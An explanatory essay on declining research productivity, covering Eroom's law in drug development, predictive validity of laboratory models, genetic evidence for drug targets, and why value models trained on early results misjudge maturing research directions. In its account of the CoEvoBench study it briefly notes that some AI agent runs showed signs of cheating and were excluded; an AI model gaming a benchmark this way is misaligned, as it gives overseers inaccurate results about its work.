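To show that new tools create easy problems as fast as research uses them up, researchers would need to measure the payoff per unit of effort before a tool arrives, while people are using it, and after they have worked through the problems it made easy. The AlphaFold studies cover only the first few years after the release, and they measure the direction of research, not its payoff. Sun and colleagues' result is the most relevant, because a decline would stop if replenishment matched depletion. It concerns only one field, though, and the decline could resume once researchers have worked through the unfamiliar proteins that AlphaFold2 made practical to study.

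Actual results are available for the Erdős problems, as are costs for Epoch's own attempts. New models have added solutions faster than people did alone, but the list is fixed, so each solution leaves fewer problems on it to solve. Solving the whole list with a new tool could leave mathematics with more good problems than before, or fewer. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because AI now solves them. A tool that makes problems easy for one kind of searcher can therefore make them less attractive to another.

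Both cases are also unusual. AlphaFold2 earned a Nobel Prize, and researchers chose to study it because it was a sudden and dramatic success. Such a case helps show how much one tool can add, but not how often similar tools arrive. An average over many tools, including disappointing ones, would be better evidence of whether a field can rely on new tools. The closest thing to that average is Bloom and colleagues' figure for economy-wide research productivity, which fell.

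A new tool can also make a value model too pessimistic. Before July 2021, a model trained on crystallographers' records would have correctly predicted that proteins with no relatives of known structure were slow and expensive to work on. After DeepMind published AlphaFold's structure predictions that month, the same model would have led a laboratory to avoid the proteins that had just become easier to study.

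## Whether problems got harder or choices got worse in drug development

Drug development, unlike most fields, keeps a record of the ideas that people tried and dropped, because companies test each candidate in stages and a regulator decides which ones to approve. Laboratory and animal tests come first. Phase I trials then check mainly for safety in people, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials test it in large groups. Only about one in ten programmes that reach phase I leads to an approved drug. These records make it easier to tell whether good candidates have become rarer or companies have got worse at picking them.

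### The long fall and what followed

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, compared the industry's research spending with the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. They found that approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is roughly a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards) because the tools of drug research had meanwhile improved about as fast as computer chips. During the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the number of drug-like compounds that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

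Eroom's law implies that research productivity fell about thirtyfold between 1970 and 2014, whereas Bloom and colleagues found a fivefold fall. Part of the gap arises because they divided spending by skilled wages, which rose faster than prices. Their period also includes the first years of a recovery in productivity.

Failed trials can explain only part of the hundredfold fall. Even if every candidate that entered trials in 1950 had reached the market, a drop to one in ten would make each approved drug only ten times as expensive. Spending per candidate that reaches trials, including laboratory work on compounds that never get that far, must therefore have risen at least tenfold.

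Scannell and his co-authors proposed four main causes. New drugs have to beat the cheap and effective ones already on sale, as if every new song had to be better than the Beatles. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies have tended to add people and money without much thought about what they would achieve. Researchers have relied too much on screening huge numbers of compounds against single molecules, instead of older tests on animals and people. Competition from old drugs and stricter regulation make success rarer or more expensive even for companies with good judgement, while relying too much on mass screening would be a poor choice of method.

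The fall in productivity stopped around 2010. In a later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell describes the recovery as modest compared with what came before. Yearly approvals have roughly doubled from the 20 to 30 usual until then, but each new drug now suits fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026). The FDA had designated half of the 2025 drugs as treatments for rare diseases, defined in the United States as those with fewer than 200,000 patients.

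Sources disagree on whether this amounts to a turnaround. *The endless frontier?* reports a recent increase in productivity, based on how often projects moved to the next phase within four years. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) covers the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023. It finds that costs have stabilised at over $3.5 billion per new drug, but that too many candidates still fail in late trials for a lasting recovery. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. It estimates the yearly return on research spending in 2025 at 7.0%, or 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity.

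### How a slightly worse test cancels a much larger search

Drug discovery tools improved while output fell, which is hard to explain unless something else got much worse. Scannell and Bosley (2016) suggest in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that predictive validity declined, meaning that laboratory tests became worse at ranking drug candidates in the order they would rank in patients. The paper measures predictive validity by the correlation ρ between the two rankings, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

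In their model, every candidate has a laboratory score Y and a score in patients R. Both scores follow bell curves, with correlation ρ. The company develops the candidates whose laboratory score passes a threshold y, and a candidate succeeds if its score in patients passes another threshold r. The hit rate is then

h = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

The laboratory threshold also sets how many compounds the company has to test. If it develops only the top thousandth, it has to test about a thousand for each one it takes forward, so faster screening lets it be choosier. The table shows the hit rates the formula gives if one compound in a hundred would succeed in patients.

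| Compounds tested for each one developed | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 21% | 34% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 28% | 46% |

A company that tests 1,000 compounds with a correlation of 0.5 does slightly better than one that tests 10,000 with a correlation of 0.4. The loss is greater at lower correlations, where going from 0.4 to 0.3 cancels nearly all the benefit of testing a hundred times as many compounds. Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 indistinguishable from noise, whereas anyone would notice a tenfold rise in throughput. At a correlation of zero, every entry in the table would be 1%, however many compounds were tested.

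Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good one. In another of their calculations, the top tenth of candidates passes each test and the top tenth would succeed in patients. Finding one success then requires screening 14 candidates with a single test whose correlation with results in patients is 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. A second test can even lower the hit rate if it agrees closely with the first but only weakly with results in patients, because two laboratory tests that agree may share the same mistake.

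The model also covers a rising standard with an unchanged test. Suppose better existing drugs mean that only one compound in a thousand is now good enough, instead of one in a hundred. With a correlation of 0.5 and 1,000 compounds tested, the hit rate falls from 23% to about 5%. A manager who saw only the hit rate might well conclude that the laboratory had become worse at choosing compounds.

Scannell and Bosley attribute the fall to good tests becoming unnecessary once they have led to successful drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people. When the patents on those drugs expired, generic copies appeared, often at about 10% of the original price. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill over 90%. This competition left little money to be made from another antibiotic, however easy it might have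 been to find. Companies moved on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where the laboratory models are poor. Those models stay in use for decades because they don't produce the successful drugs that would make them unnecessary.

This account fits the recovery too. For some cancers and rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, researchers can now match a laboratory model to patients who share its genetic fault, so tests in the model better predict how those patients will respond. The account also helps explain why drug research did well in the 1950s and 1960s with few compounds and little theory. Doctors tried drugs on patients early, in ways that would now be unacceptable, and one patient's response predicts other patients' responses very well.

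Scannell and Bosley's calculations are better supported than the decline in predictive validity, which they call a hypothesis. They got similar results with most, though not all, of the other distributions they tried in place of the bell curve. But nobody has tested large numbers of compounds in several laboratory models and then in people, so nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, let alone show that it fell.

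### Evidence that better choosing helps

If poor choices are part of the problem, companies that choose better should succeed more often. AstraZeneca is the best known case. The company reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010, when it brought more compounds into late trials than its competitors but lost them at a higher rate. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) sets out the five criteria that came from the review: the right target (the molecule in the body that the drug acts on), tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The share of candidate drugs that made it through phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

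That is nearly a fivefold improvement, but several things could have caused it. *Six decades of evidence*, part of a dispute over animal testing, points out that AstraZeneca changed target selection, dosing studies, patient selection and safety tests together, so the result can't show how much each change contributed. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. If AstraZeneca moved towards targets that other companies had already shown to work, it chose easier problems, and its judgement on any given problem may not have improved. Some recovery was also likely without reform, since companies tend to overhaul their methods after an unusually bad run.

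Genetic evidence gives a cleaner test, because anyone can apply the same rule to thousands of projects. Some people carry variants of a gene that make a disease more or less likely. Such a variant is a kind of natural trial of any drug that acts on the protein the gene encodes. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. About 7% of the pairs had genetic support, and these were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to get from phase I to the market. If about 9% of unsupported programmes succeed, about 23% of supported ones do.

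The advantage of genetic support was larger, at 3.7 times, when the support came from a catalogue of inherited disorders, most of them caused by a single gene. It also grew with researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that support more than doubled the chance of approval when the responsible gene was clear. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials that companies stopped had 27% lower odds of genetic support than other trials.

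Researchers discovered most of this genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, so companies can't have given the supported projects more money or attention because of it. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* notes that this leaves open how much better a company would do by using genetics to choose projects. People who already know a gene as a drug target may also be quicker to name it as the cause of a disease. King and colleagues did run the most relevant kind of test, and found that single-gene evidence predicted later successes.

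Companies have made little use of genetic evidence so far. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of the target–disease pairs in active trials and for 4.2% of those that companies had abandoned, a difference that could be due to chance. Among targets that had reached trials and had genetic support for at least one disease, companies had tried them in 17 diseases without that support for every one with it. Much of the evidence is recent, though, and programmes that started from a genetic finding took 13 years on average to reach their first trial. These figures show that companies have room to choose better, but not that their choices used to be better.

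### One hit rate, two explanations

Suppose 30% of drug candidates are good, and a company picks 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, which gives it a hit rate of 63%. Its hit rate then falls to 30%.

If the base rate is still 30%, the company now does no better than picking at random. But if the base rate has fallen to about 10%, the company could be choosing as well as before. From a pool of 1,000 candidates, it would then pick 80 of the 100 good ones and 180 of the 900 bad ones, for a hit rate of 80/260, or 31%. In the first case the company should change how it chooses candidates, and in the second it should look for a different disease.

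Scannell and Bosley similarly argue that blaming low research output on the loss of low-hanging fruit is often circular, because people take the low output itself as evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder to make.

Their own hypothesis combines the two explanations. If companies cure the diseases that have good laboratory models and move to diseases that don't, they can get worse at choosing drug candidates without becoming any less careful, because they have used up the problems they were good at. Scannell treats the exhaustion of opportunities and the loss of productive methods as linked for this reason. A measure of skill such as "picks 80% of the good candidates" applies to a particular kind of problem and may not carry over to another.

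### Ways to tell them apart

Developing some of the rejected candidates would quickly show which company has skill. Good candidates are as common among the unskilled company's rejects as among its picks, so about 30% of its rejects would succeed. The skilled company rejects 740 candidates, of which 20 are good, or about 3%. If each company developed 20 randomly chosen rejects, the first would expect six successes and the second fewer than one.

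Nobody would give patients rejected drugs just to measure how well drugs are selected, but chemists have tested low-ranked molecules in the laboratory. In *Ultra-large library docking for discovering new chemotypes*, Lyu and colleagues (2019) used a computer program to score 138 million virtual molecules by how well they should fit a dopamine receptor in the brain. They then made and tested 549 of them, including some with poor scores. The share that bound to the receptor fell steadily as the scores got worse, so the scores did predict binding. From these results they estimated that about 453,000 molecules in the library would bind, a base rate of about 0.3%. They could not have calculated this rate by testing only the top-scoring molecules. The experiment measured only binding, which is far from showing that a molecule would help a patient.

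Giving the same chooser old and new problems can show whether problems got harder or choices got worse, as long as the chooser doesn't know how the old ones turned out. A company that now scores 63% on candidates from its early years and 30% on recent ones is facing harder problems, or problems on which its tests are less informative. If it scores 30% on both, its choices have got worse. People usually know how famous old problems turned out, so a fixed rule is easier to test than a person.

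Genetic evidence seems to be as good a filter for drug candidates as it used to be. Minikel and colleagues compared genetic links to disease that researchers discovered in different years. The advantage of having genetic support was slightly greater for links from 2007–2010, mostly because of drugs for cholesterol and heart disease, but the overall effect of the year was well within what chance could produce. Many people had expected newer links to be less valuable, because the early studies found the common variants with large effects.

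This result concerns only selection skill. The 2.6 is the ratio of the success rate of supported programmes to that of unsupported ones, so it would stay the same if both rates halved. To find out whether drug development has become harder, one would track the success rate of unsupported programmes over time.

The same study uses type 2 diabetes to show how little the early successes can reveal. Large studies raised the number of genes associated with the disease from 217 to 862. Of the first 217, one was the target of a marketed drug that had no other genetic support (0.46%). Of the 645 new ones, two were targets of marketed drugs (0.31%). With so few drugs, the rate could have fallen by a third or not at all. Among 19 genes in which a single fault can cause the disease, four were targets of marketed drugs.

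**Funding by lottery** measures the base rate directly if the draw includes proposals that experts would have rejected. In the example, 100 grants drawn from the whole pool would produce about 30 successes if the chooser had lost its skill, and about ten if the problems had become harder. Real lotteries rarely include rejected proposals. In its Experiment! programme, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation let a jury pick its favourites and then drew further winners by lot from other proposals that the jury considered good enough. Comparing the two groups would show whether the jury can tell good proposals from excellent ones, but not how many good ideas it had rejected.

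Researchers can test expert rankings without an experiment by comparing old scores with later results. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) did this for more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work, so reviewers had some skill. But when Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants in the top fifth of scores, where nearly all funding decisions now fall, the scores predicted productivity poorly.

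Both studies cover only proposals that won funding, so neither shows what the rejected ones would have achieved, and citations are a doubtful measure of success. Comparing reviewers' scores with results could still help explain the decline. If the scores predicted results as well in 2008 as in 1980 while the average grant achieved less, the pool of ideas probably got worse. If the scores had stopped predicting results, the reviewers would be the more likely cause.

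### Whether incentives made people choose worse

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, argue that scientists now have less reason to look for good ideas, and that such ideas have not become harder to find. In their model, an idea has a life cycle. When it is new, scientists have to play with it, mostly without success, to learn what it is good for. Later it produces breakthroughs, and after that mainly small improvements. Since the 1970s, universities and funders have increasingly judged scientists by citations. Work on a young idea earns few citations because few people are working on it yet. Scientists therefore crowd into established topics, and too few do the early work that later breakthroughs depend on.

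In this account, there are as many good ideas as ever, but people choose the wrong ones to work on. The model shows only that citations could have this effect. Measuring how much of the slowdown they caused would require something like comparing fields or countries that adopted citation counts at different times.

Works in Progress reports more direct evidence from the life sciences. When an eminent researcher dies unexpectedly, their collaborators publish less, and newcomers enter the field with work that is unusually likely to be influential. A death doesn't add good ideas to a field, so if newcomers do better straight afterwards, some good ideas must already have been within reach, and people were avoiding them or had been kept away.

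Drug companies have less incentive to improve laboratory models than to make new compounds. They can patent a compound, but a better model soon helps their competitors too. Once an early trial shows that a mechanism works, any company can use the result without having paid for the model behind it. Scannell concludes that companies spend too much on new chemistry and too little on finding out which chemistry is worth testing. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Managers can also count compounds but can only make an educated guess about a model's quality, so a screening department can report higher output more easily than better models.

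An incentive that was always there can explain why choices are poor but not why they got worse. Packalen and Bhattacharya's explanation avoids this problem because the use of citations grew. Drug companies have had little reward for better models for as long as patents have existed, but this became more harmful than it had been in 1960 because chemistry got much cheaper and the diseases with good models lost their commercial value. A decline in researchers' ability, as in Ekerdt and Wu's account, could also lower selection skill.

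## Why a model trained on early results overrates a maturing direction

A value model can be good at telling promising ideas from poor ones and still give forecasts that are far too high once a direction matures. Any one of three problems is enough to cause this error. The average payoff so far is a poor estimate of the next one. Researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first, so the ideas they have tried aren't a fair sample of those that remain. Research records also tend to leave out failures and costs, which hides the decline in payoffs.

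### Average and marginal return

The average return on a direction is the total gain so far divided by the total effort so far. The marginal return is the gain to expect from the next unit of effort. Suppose that after n experiments a direction has produced a total gain of

G(n) = 100(1 − e^(−n/100))

The average return is then G(n)/n, and the marginal return is close to e^(−n/100).

A simple random search produces this curve. Suppose a direction contains 100 discoveries of equal value, and each experiment finds one of them at random, whether or not somebody has already found it. At first nearly every result is new. After 200 experiments, researchers have found about 86 of the 100, so the next experiment has about a 13.5% chance of finding something new. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) derives a curve of the same shape from a model of discovery.

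| Experiments so far | Total gain | Average return | Marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 139 | 75 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 86 | 0.43 | 0.135 |
| 392 | 98 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Suppose a rival direction yields a steady 0.25 per experiment. After 200 experiments the first direction has averaged 0.43, so the rival looks worse. But the next 100 experiments would yield 8.6 units in the first direction and 25 in the rival. The laboratory should have switched after 139 experiments. If it compares averages, it will stay until about the 392nd, and the extra 253 experiments will yield 23 units instead of the 63 they would have yielded in the rival direction.

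A value model trained only on the first 50 experiments would do worse still. It would predict 0.79 for the next experiment, nearly six times the true figure of 0.135. Even the average over all 200 experiments leads to an impossible forecast, because another 200 at 0.43 each would bring the total to 173, but the direction can yield at most 100. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) makes the general point that on any measure with a ceiling, successive improvements must shrink towards zero, because together they can't exceed the distance left. No such proof exists for a measure without a ceiling.

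Oil exploration data show the gap between average and marginal return because companies also record the wells that find nothing. Drew, Grender and Turner's *Atlas of Discovery Rate Profiles* (US Geological Survey, 1983) covers 35 American oil and gas provinces. In one of them, the Chautauqua platform, fewer than 2,000 exploratory wells had found over 7 billion barrels by 1930. Another 11,500 wells, drilled up to 1975, found only about 1 billion more. The early wells found at least 3.5 million barrels each on average, and the later ones about 87,000. The average over the whole period was about 600,000 barrels per well, roughly seven times the later wells' average.

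Those later wells may still have been worth drilling. Drew and his co-authors explain that companies keep exploring as long as they find fields large enough to be worth developing, and in several provinces small fields turned up at a nearly constant rate throughout. Similarly, a research direction can still be the best use of additional effort long after its most productive period.

In a bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly between options and learns each one's payoff only by trying it. Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017), in *Rotting Bandits*, studied a version in which an option's expected payoff can fall as people use it but never rise. They proved that the best rule is to always choose the option with the highest marginal return, meaning the expected payoff from using it once more. To see why, take any plan that departs from this rule, insert the choice with the highest next payoff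 at the point where it departs, and drop the plan's final choice to make room. Since payoffs never rise, the dropped choice can't have been worth more than the inserted one.

Levine and colleagues also ran a simulation in which one option always paid 0.5 on average, while the other paid 1.0 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 afterwards. The second option's average stays above 0.5 until its 45,000th use, so someone who went by plain averages would never leave it in the simulation's 30,000 choices and would collect 16,500 units instead of a possible 18,750. In all 100 runs, a method that averages only recent results did better than UCB1, a standard method that uses each option's whole history. They designed this test to show the danger of relying on the whole history, so it doesn't show how often such cases arise.

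### Trying the best ideas first

Early success can also mislead when researchers try the best ideas first. Suppose a direction holds 100 ideas, of which 20 would work. Researchers with some skill at picking ideas try 20 of them, and 12 succeed. Their success rate is 60%, but only 8 of the remaining 80 ideas, or 10%, would work. A value model trained on the first 20 results would predict a success rate for the remaining ideas that is six times the true rate.

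The size of the error depends on how good the early researchers were:

| Good ideas among the first 20 tried | Success rate so far | Success rate of the remaining 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (worse than chance) | 10% | 22.5% |
| 4 (random choice) | 20% | 20% |
| 12 (skilled choice) | 60% | 10% |
| 20 (perfect choice) | 100% | 0% |

A direction with a better early record has worse ideas left to test. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes the same effect in a simulation where agents test hypotheses and never return them to the pool. Highly selective agents use up the productive hypotheses early, whereas unselective agents mostly remove bad ones, which raises the share of productive hypotheses in the pool.

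Recording more detail about each idea may not help. Suppose the researchers first tried the ideas resembling something that had worked elsewhere. If the records don't mention the resemblance, the 80 untried ideas look just like the 20 tried ones. If the records do mention it, all 20 tried ideas share the feature, and the model has no results from ideas without it. Either way, nothing in the data would lead the model to predict 10% for the untried ideas.

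The researchers' own hit rate will fall too. If they again picked 60% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones from the remaining 80, their hit rate would be 40%. But they have already passed over the eight good ideas that remain, so unless they have learned something since, they will probably do worse than that.

The next successes may also be of a different kind. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems design experiments and learn from the results, reports that the strongest submissions contained no novel ideas. Progress came mainly from tuning settings and adapting known methods, and it may slow if further gains need deeper ideas. A value model trained on those successes would have few examples of good new ideas to learn from.

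The best results can come first even when nobody chooses well. According to *Exploration history and random drilling models* (1976), explorers in the United States found the largest oil fields first, and success per unit of drilling effort had declined exponentially since 1929. A model of random drilling explains the main features of that history, because large fields are easier to hit by accident.

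Much the same happens in other searches for physical things. Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, found that the average diameter of newly discovered minor planets, most of them asteroids, shrank by about 2.5% a year between 1802 and 2008, halving roughly every 28 years. An exponential curve fitted this decline closely. The average size of newly described mammals fell at a similar rate, but the fit was much looser, and Arbesman notes that the trend may partly reflect how many mammals are small. He uses size as a proxy for how easy something was to find, not for its value, since a new species of shrew may matter as much to a zoologist as a new species of deer.

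### Records that leave out failures and costs

Few fields keep systematic records of failed experiments. Suppose researchers in a young direction run 100 experiments, 30 of which succeed, and publish every success but only one failure in ten. The literature then contains 30 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 81%. Later, only 5 experiments in 100 succeed. At the same publication rates, the literature from this period contains 5 successes and 9 or 10 failures, a success rate of about 34%. The true success rate has fallen sixfold, but the published rate has fallen by a factor of less than two and a half. If researchers published no failures, the published rate would be 100% in both periods and would give a value model no sign of the decline.

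Papers also record what researchers chose to do, which is not the same as what was worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI agents anticipate the problems and methods that researchers go on to pursue. It compares the agents' proposals with later papers, but does not assume that every published paper is good, and it allows that a proposal matching no later paper could be a valuable direction that nobody pursued. A value model trained on published papers would favour a direction that people keep working in out of habit.

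Counting successes can hide a fall in their size. Astronomers have found more near-Earth asteroids almost every year, but the larger objects fell from over half of the finds in 2011 to under a quarter in 2022, according to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023). Surveys have already found most of the very largest asteroids, and the orbits of the rest make them hard to spot. At the current rate, finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres would take more than 30 years. It will probably take much longer, because yearly finds of the larger objects should fall as fewer remain.

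Growth in the effort behind each result is just as easy to miss. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that the number of experiments behind each publication has doubled. A value model that predicts the payoff of a paper from earlier papers could predict it correctly and still overstate the return on effort by a factor of two. Similarly, the list of NanoGPT speedrun records shows how much each record cut the training time but not how many hours of work it took.

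### When the ranking survives

Overly high forecasts do little harm if the laboratory uses them only to rank directions and payoffs have fallen by the same proportion in every direction. The table shows the payoff per experiment in three directions, as predicted from early results and as it might be now.

| Direction | Predicted | Now, if all fall by two thirds | Now, if they fall unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
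| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With equal declines, a laboratory that runs 100 experiments in A gets 30 units instead of the 90 it expected, but no other direction would have given it more. With unequal declines, A yields 10 units and B would have yielded 40, so the laboratory has chosen the worse direction.

Even an equal decline can do harm when a decision depends on the size of the forecast gains as well as their order. If an experiment must gain at least 0.5 units to be worth its cost, a laboratory that follows the model would run A and B, although neither is worth running any more. A laboratory that sets its total budget from the forecasts would overspend for the same reason.

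The ranking of ideas within a single direction can hold up better. If the only change is that good ideas have become rarer, and they still look like earlier good ideas (label shift), the order of the candidates stays the same and only their predicted chances of success are wrong.

Payoffs are unlikely to fall equally across research directions, though. They fall as researchers work on a direction, and researchers who follow a value model put more effort into the directions it ranks highest. Payoffs in those directions then fall fastest, so following the model helps to make its ranking wrong, starting with the top-ranked directions.

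*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) measures the resulting loss as the payoffs missed on underused options minus the payoffs received from overused ones. For the 100 extra experiments in the first example, the loss is 25 − 8.6 = 16.4 units. The loss is small when two directions have nearly the same marginal return, and it is zero as long as the favoured direction is still the best one, however much its returns have declined.

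### Predicting from the state of a direction

A developer could avoid much of this by training the value model on each direction's age, the effort already spent on it and its most recent gains, as well as its results. The training data would cover many fields, including some in which progress had largely stopped. Such a model could learn that payoffs usually fall as effort accumulates.

On the curve from the first example, the model would need only the gains from the first two blocks of 100 experiments. The first block brings 63 units and the second brings 23, a ratio of 0.37. If gains keep shrinking by the same ratio, the third block will bring about 8.6 units, which matches the curve. This forecast doesn't require knowing the ceiling in advance. Moderate measurement errors wouldn't change the decision either. If the second block had been measured at 30 units, the forecast would have been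 about 14, still well below the rival's 25.

Research on rotting bandits supports this reply. Levine and colleagues gave their method seven possible decay curves and had it infer which one each of ten options followed. In one of their tests, it beat the method based on recent results in all 100 runs. Seznec and colleagues dealt with the harder case in which the shape of the decline is unknown. Old results are a poor guide to the next payoff, but ignoring them makes the estimate noisier because there are fewer results to average. Their method compares options on the latest result alone, then on the last two, then the last three, and so on, and drops an option once it is worse by more than chance is likely to explain. They proved that its worst-case loss grows hardly faster than in problems where payoffs stay constant. But a learner in these problems gets a result after every choice, whereas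 it may take years to learn what an attempt in a research direction was worth.

An earlier study had described how returns from oil exploration fell in the Permian basin. Drew and colleagues tested whether the same description fitted elsewhere, and in many of the 35 provinces they found a similar or nearly identical pattern: a burst of large finds, a rapid fall, then a long period at a low but stable rate. They recommend forecasting with a "discovery process model", which uses the sizes of the fields, the area to search, the efficiency of drilling, and the numbers of wells and discoveries so far. Geologists were making this kind of state-aware prediction decades before anyone built a value model for research.

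Geologists had unusually good data, though. To learn how directions become depleted, a model needs a running total of effort in each one, including failures and costs, and gains measured in a unit comparable across fields. It needs the figures as they stood at the time, because later revisions can reveal how a direction turned out. It also needs many directions, since ten thousand experiments in five directions are only five examples of how a direction matures. Applying what a model learned in one field to a distant one is also risky. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each advance makes the next one much harder in the economy as a whole but only slightly harder in chips, so a model that learned how quickly one kind of progress slows could badly misjudge another.

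A young field has few mature directions to learn from. Time alone may not fix this, because people leave a direction when its payoffs fall. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) studies a search problem in which each generation learns from the one before, but the record leaves out what earlier searchers would have found if they had kept going. In this setting, the missing data do no harm to fully rational learners but mislead people who expect a run of good or bad luck to reverse itself.

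Even a learner that makes no mistakes can't learn from its data how payoffs change after the data end. Suppose a laboratory always leaves a direction after 100 experiments, when the marginal return has fallen from 1.0 to 0.37. A straight line through those figures reaches zero after about 158 experiments. After 200 experiments, the return would be 0.135 on the exponential curve and still 0.37 if payoffs levelled off. The rival direction's steady 0.25 lies between these forecasts, so the choice of direction depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The few directions that people did stay with give biased evidence, because people were more likely to stay where payoffs were holding up.

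AI agents could supply some of the missing data, since they can run a whole small research project in a day and log every attempt. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of how such agents search, records the "late-gain fraction", the share of a run's total improvement that came in its second half. On the exponential curve, this fraction is 44% after 50 experiments, 27% after 200 and 12% after 400, while a direction with steady returns would stay at 50%. A value model could use this fraction as a simple sign of how far a direction has matured.

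But when agents' progress slows, the cause may be the agents' limits more than the direction's. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues gave five AI models 24 hours at a time to improve a small language model and the code that connects it to its tools. Each agent's first scored version typically brought about three quarters of the total gain. Among the 28 reviewed runs that improved and showed no sign of cheating, the first rise was the largest in 25. Even the best agent closed only a little over four fifths of the gap to a reference system, so better results were clearly possible and the steep start is not good evidence of rapid depletion. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the agents were good at making a first improvement and poor at learning from its results. A value model trained on these runs might wrongly mark down directions in which people could still make progress.

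### Directions that reopen

A model trained while a direction is stagnant underrates it when a new tool or approach restores its payoffs. By about its 3,000th exploratory well, the Gulf of Mexico looked like an ordinary maturing province, with less than 2 million barrels found per well. Then companies made large gas discoveries in a younger layer of rock, and over the next 500 wells the figure rose to nearly 8 million. Offshore exploration proceeds in stages that depend partly on water depth. In the Anadarko basin, a new phase of discovery began after about 9,000 wells, in rocks more than 10,000 feet down.

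State-aware prediction doesn't solve this problem by itself. After 3,000 wells, the Gulf's age, the effort already spent there and its recent results would all have lowered the model's forecast for it. The model would also need evidence that something had changed, and a single good result is weak evidence of that. For example, in 1970, after roughly 7,000 wells in the Mid-Gulf Coast basin, explorers found the Jay field, one of the largest onshore discoveries of its time. Drew and colleagues treat it as a rare event that interrupted a long period of low returns.

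Lu and colleagues point out that the approach that now dominates artificial intelligence spent decades as a minority programme that most researchers had given up on. They also find that neither publication counts nor peer review reliably shows which line of work will start the next wave. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recalls claims in 2022 that deep learning was reaching diminishing returns, and observes that AI systems have so far progressed past each predicted plateau, though one could still come. A value model trained on those claims would have steered a laboratory away from several years of rapid progress.

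Undervaluing a direction can also last longer than overvaluing it. A laboratory that overrates a direction works on it, gets poor results and eventually corrects its estimate, but one that underrates a direction stays away and so gets no new results that could correct it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

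Suppose a laboratory has a value model trained on experiments 301 to 400 of the first example, which returned about 0.03 units each. A new instrument then raises the true return to 0.6. The laboratory keeps choosing the rival at 0.25 and loses 35 units in every 100 experiments, about twice what it lost by overrating the direction earlier. Relying on recent results makes this error worse, since a model trained on all 400 experiments would estimate the return at 0.245, almost level with the rival. The proof that the highest next payoff is always the best choice doesn't apply here, because it assumes that payoffs never rise. A few experiments in the neglected direction would reveal the change, but the laboratory would have to run them against the model's advice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* similarly recommends retesting anything that AI agents couldn't do each time a new model appears.

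## Tests of models that predict research results

Several groups have trained AI models to predict research results. In most of their tests, the model predicts which of two ideas for solving the same problem will work better, but a laboratory needs more than that to choose a research direction.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of research ideas from papers at AI conferences. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, and the one that won on more benchmarks counts as better. One pair, for example, contains two methods for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when the training data of the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ends.

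The test showed the model each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as right only if the model picked the better idea both times. GPT-4.1 scored about 52% even when it could look up older papers, about the same as tossing a coin once for each pair. After further training on 6,000 past pairs, it scored 77%.

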